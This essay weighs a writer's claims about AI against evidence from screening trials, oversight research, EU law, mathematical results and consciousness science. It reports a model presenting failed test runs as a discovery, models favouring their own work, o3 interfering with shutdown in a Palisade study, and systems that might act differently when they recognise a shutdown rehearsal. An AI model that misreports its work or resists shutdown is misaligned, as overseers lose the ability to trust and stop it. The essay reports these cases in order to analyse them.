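*Augmentation or erosion?* names breast screening as one of the two areas of medicine with the strongest evidence that AI helps. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this standard reading or screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

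Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is a little too confident about cancers that appear between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

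A radiologist still looked at every scan, so Santacaterina could fairly cite the trial as an example of AI serving as a tool. Yet an algorithm decided which scans a second radiologist would read, and the women were, if anything, better off as a result. The trial did not test AI alone, but another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), and one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Judged only on cancer detection, the case for keeping a radiologist in the process is fairly weak.

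### Why human overseers miss errors

People who supervise automated systems often defer to them and check less carefully, a tendency researchers call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the software raised no alert, or follow bad advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Green describes London police officers overseeing live facial recognition who judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Long reliance on automation may also weaken the skills an overseer needs, as the colonoscopy study suggested.

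People also overrule software when they shouldn't. Judges in several parts of the United States have often rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and many have treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

Green examined 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, on human oversight of government algorithms. He concludes that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies require. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Explanations, a popular answer to the black-box problem, can make people trust wrong advice more. The evidence on explanations is mixed, though. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but their 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output.

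He also objects that oversight rules make bad systems look safe and shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the junior staff who operate it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it never changes a sentence, and that when it does, the judge's discretion is weak protection because judges often use it badly.

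He proposes that an agency should first justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then win public approval before using it. This is close to Santacaterina's advice that companies settle their values before they choose technology, and it is a better safeguard than trusting an individual to catch errors later. His case against individual oversight is strong but incomplete, because he himself cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes.

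### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, still relies heavily on human oversight. The oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that analyse CVs, mark school exams or assess loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The text of the rules, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

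Article 14 also names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, a modest demand given how hard the bias is to overcome. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, argues that the law's focus on suppliers deals poorly with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a clerk with two minutes for each case will probably defer to the score even if she is aware of the bias.

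These requirements are not yet in force. In July the European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. A system already in use by the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a credit-scoring model in early 2027 could therefore keep it for years without meeting Article 14.

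The bank would still have to follow the EU's older data protection law, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green objects that a company can avoid this restriction by having an employee nominally approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

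## Whether machines can match human intelligence

Santacaterina believes that a person checking a machine's output contributes something no machine could. In the preface to *Adaptive Resilience*, she writes that computers "imitate some of the structures of the human brain" without reproducing the complexity of human thought, and that AI can't fully grasp reality. She adds that knowing part of the brain's structure doesn't explain the whole.

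She went further in a 2024 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk. According to the interview's notes, which paraphrase her, she said that AI lacks consciousness, empathy and intuition and can't generate new meaning or ideas as people do. She also doubted that anyone would achieve AGI, arguing that forecasts of it don't account for how complex and changeable human intelligence is. A 13-minute section of the interview is titled "The AGI Delusion". The notes to Love & Philosophy are vaguer, though one chapter title includes the phrase "Irreplaceable Value of Human Experience".

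Santacaterina conflates three questions that need separate answers: what machines can do, whether they experience anything, and whether people have a worth that performance doesn't measure. A machine could outdo every living mathematician without feeling anything, and people might matter just as much whatever machines can do or feel.

### What machines can do

The gaps in brain science matter little here, because engineers can match what a brain does without copying how it works. Chess programs overtook the best players in the 1990s by searching millions of positions, which no grandmaster does. Santacaterina's point about reality sets a standard that people can't meet either, since she says in the same preface that we "do not fully understand" the laws of nature.

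Her remark about the nuances of natural language has dated badly, even for poetry. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's famously hard 1941 literature course. The model built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list and annotated the poems with Auden's own writing about them. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, found no major errors. But the first version was joyless and the second childish, and when he asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model gave confident readings without considering Auden's. It found none of these faults on its own, though it fixed each within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

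AI also copes better with unfamiliar situations than the preface suggests. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out by exploring. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the head of the foundation behind the test said that the model had beaten the human benchmark for efficiency on 96% of levels. The puzzles are much simpler than a market or a hospital, though.

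Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against the claim that AI can't produce new ideas. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when certain formulas can be reversed, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In November he announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge, who works for Claude's maker, Anthropic, wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

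The invariant subspace problem shows more clearly what the AI contributed. A linear operator is a rule that moves every point of a space in a regular way, for instance by stretching or rotating the space. In a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, every such rule maps at least one line into itself. The setting that matters most for mathematical physics is infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator there similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space.

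The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) ("Has an AI solved the invariant subspace problem?") explains the method. Claude started from operators on finite spaces that send every point to zero after enough repetitions. It extended these to the infinite space, using larger and larger finite spaces, and took the limit of the resulting sequence. It then showed that assuming an invariant subspace exists leads to a contradiction.

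While working on the proof, Claude read a construction from an October result by OpenAI, which had settled a weaker version of the question. OpenAI's construction kept the building blocks apart, while Claude's linked copies of the same block through small disturbances. Human mathematicians also build on each other's work like this. Claude can't simply have looked up the answer, because two papers from 2023 had claimed the opposite, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

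The audit also addresses the reasonable worry that a computer-checked proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one mathematicians care about. The auditors ran the proof through three independent checkers and traced the formal statement back to its basic definitions, which matched the original problem. When they removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the statement false, the proof failed as it should.

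Credit for such results can be hard to divide. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, but later had to acknowledge a contribution by Spanish mathematicians. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) includes the quotation "The method is ours" in its headline.

### Where machines still fall short

Mathematicians had already posed all these problems, and a computer can check a finished proof. Few decisions in a company are like that. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own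 output to better work by people.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of a missed key finding from an earlier round of the tests. In this pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models, which would have misled a manager who read only the summary.

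Epoch's tests make AI look a little weaker than it is, because the researchers drop tasks that AI has mastered. They removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing acceptable charts on the first try most of the time. Epoch's employees are also skilled researchers, so a model that falls short of them may still do better than many people.

Other tests of originality had similar results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a study in which 936 AI agents wrote and reviewed research for twelve weeks. The agents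 were fairly reliable at finding mistakes but had few new ideas. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected something they had claimed before their studies came out, which is more self-criticism than the Epoch tests would suggest.

Santacaterina is therefore wrong that AI can't produce new ideas, at least if a new idea means one that works and that nobody has had before. The evidence from late 2026 fits a narrower claim, that AI is still poor at deciding which questions matter and at detecting when its own work has gone wrong. Directors spend much of their time on these tasks. AI may get better at them, though, because nothing in the tests suggests a fixed limit.

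### Whether AGI is a delusion

Whether AGI is close depends heavily on its definition. Mollick defines it as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, and it doesn't require consciousness or empathy, so Santacaterina's objections hardly apply to it. She seems to have in mind a machine much more like a human being, which few AI companies are trying to build.

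Some academics share her dislike of the comparison. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that measuring AI against an individual's intelligence misses something essential about human intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's website, argues against the idea that all minds fit on a single scale of intelligence. Without such a scale, forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence make little sense.

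The uneven results above support this criticism. A model that settles a famous problem in mathematics and then presents its own error as a discovery can't be ranked simply above or below a competent analyst. But this doesn't protect employees, because an employer who wants to replace a translator only needs software that translates well enough, wherever it would rank on a general scale of intelligence.

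### Whether machines feel anything

Santacaterina states that AI lacks consciousness but gives no argument for it in the preface or the interview notes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth provides one in Wharton's *Are We Building Sentient Machines?*, where he separates intelligence, which is about doing things, from consciousness, which is about feeling. He thinks chatbots seem conscious because people readily attribute minds to anything that talks. Alpöge, for example, wrote "Claude and I have had a great time together" when he announced the Riemann proof, and he described Claude as having "danced, and sparkled" near the end.

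Seth also thinks consciousness may require biology. In his 2025 paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that what a brain does can't be separated from what it is made of as cleanly as a program can be separated from a computer. Brain cells have to keep themselves alive, and on his theory the most basic feelings arise as the brain tries to predict and regulate the body. A chatbot has no body to keep alive. A computer model of a brain might feel nothing, just as a computer model of digestion doesn't digest anything.

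Functionalists disagree, holding that a mental state depends on how the parts of a system interact, whatever those parts are made of. In their best-known argument, a surgeon replaces a person's brain cells one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job. The person would behave the same throughout, and it is hard to name the point at which feeling would stop. Seth replies that no artificial part could do exactly the same job, because a living cell's work includes its own metabolism.

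Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues turned functionalism into a practical method in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They listed 14 features that a conscious system should have if the leading scientific theories of consciousness are right. One theory requires a "global workspace", a central channel of limited capacity that takes information from many specialised parts and sends it back to all of them. They judged that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but found no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features. They refined the method in a 2025 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

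Researchers have started to look for related abilities in working models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models as they ran, then asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept correctly about a fifth of the time. Some theories connect this self-monitoring with consciousness, but Lindsey didn't claim that the results showed the models feel anything.

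Seth and the functionalists disagree about whether the right organisation would be enough to make a machine conscious, and no experiment has yet shown who is right. If Seth is right, a machine could have all 14 features and feel nothing. Santacaterina's flat denial is therefore too strong, though doubt about present systems is reasonable.

The mathematical results don't help settle whether AI is conscious. A proof checker accepts an argument if each step follows from the ones before, whatever produced it. Seth can accept that Claude found the invariant subspace counterexample and still deny that finding it felt like anything. For the same reason, Santacaterina can't infer from a lack of consciousness that AI will never create anything. She could define "genuine" creativity as requiring inner experience, but then her claim would give a company no reason to expect worse ideas from a machine.

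### Worth without winning

Santacaterina's stronger argument is that people matter whether or not they outperform machines. Immanuel Kant distinguished things that have a price, and can be replaced by something of equal value, from persons, who have dignity and can't be replaced in that way. A newborn baby has this dignity without being good at anything, so on this view AI progress can't lower anyone's worth.

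Santacaterina weakens her argument by resting so much on human uniqueness. In the preface she celebrates "the uniqueness of our human consciousness and ingenuity", which opens human worth to doubt each time a machine does something ingenious. In *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity* (2026), the philosopher Nayef Al-Rodhan asks how superintelligence might reshape human dignity and what moral status advanced machines should have. If machines turned out to feel, people would no longer be unique in that respect, but they would matter just as much.

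Mathematicians have begun to argue about what their work is for. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and says its real product is human understanding. Alpöge's work with AI, for example, produced more than 250,000 pages, and he admitted to presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. A company can end up in the same position if its software writes an excellent plan that nobody on the staff understands well enough to adapt when conditions change. This is a practical reason to keep people thinking, even if machines are intelligent.

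### Superintelligence and the ability to stop it

Santacaterina asks whether to keep pursuing superintelligence that people could not stop. This seems at odds with her doubts about AGI, because if machines can't match people, there should be no need to worry about machines that surpass them.

Santacaterina can hold both views, because an attempt to build superintelligence might fail and still produce something dangerous. A system can also be hard to stop without understanding anything. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. The program had no intelligence, but a design mistake made it spread much faster than he intended, and it disabled thousands of machines.

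Modern systems can also work around obstacles. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown even though the researchers had told it to allow it. They suggested that training may have rewarded the model more for finishing tasks than for following instructions. Explaining the result doesn't require assuming that o3 wanted to survive or felt anything.

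Santacaterina's doubts about AGI could make directors complacent about the danger she warns about. A director who believes that machines will always lack real intelligence may see little reason to test whether staff can shut one down.

Her question resembles the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in October 2025. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. They would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported developing it. Santacaterina's preface mentions control but not public consent, and she doesn't say who should stop the research.

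Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a looser proposal in November 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. However, their plan lets development continue in the meantime and relies on companies that profit from more capable models.

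It also needs a way to measure how far ahead of people an AI is, which is difficult if intelligence doesn't fit on one scale. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Santacaterina's condition avoids this problem because engineers can rehearse a shutdown without first deciding how intelligent a system is. A rehearsal is weaker evidence if the system can recognise it and behave differently in a real shutdown.
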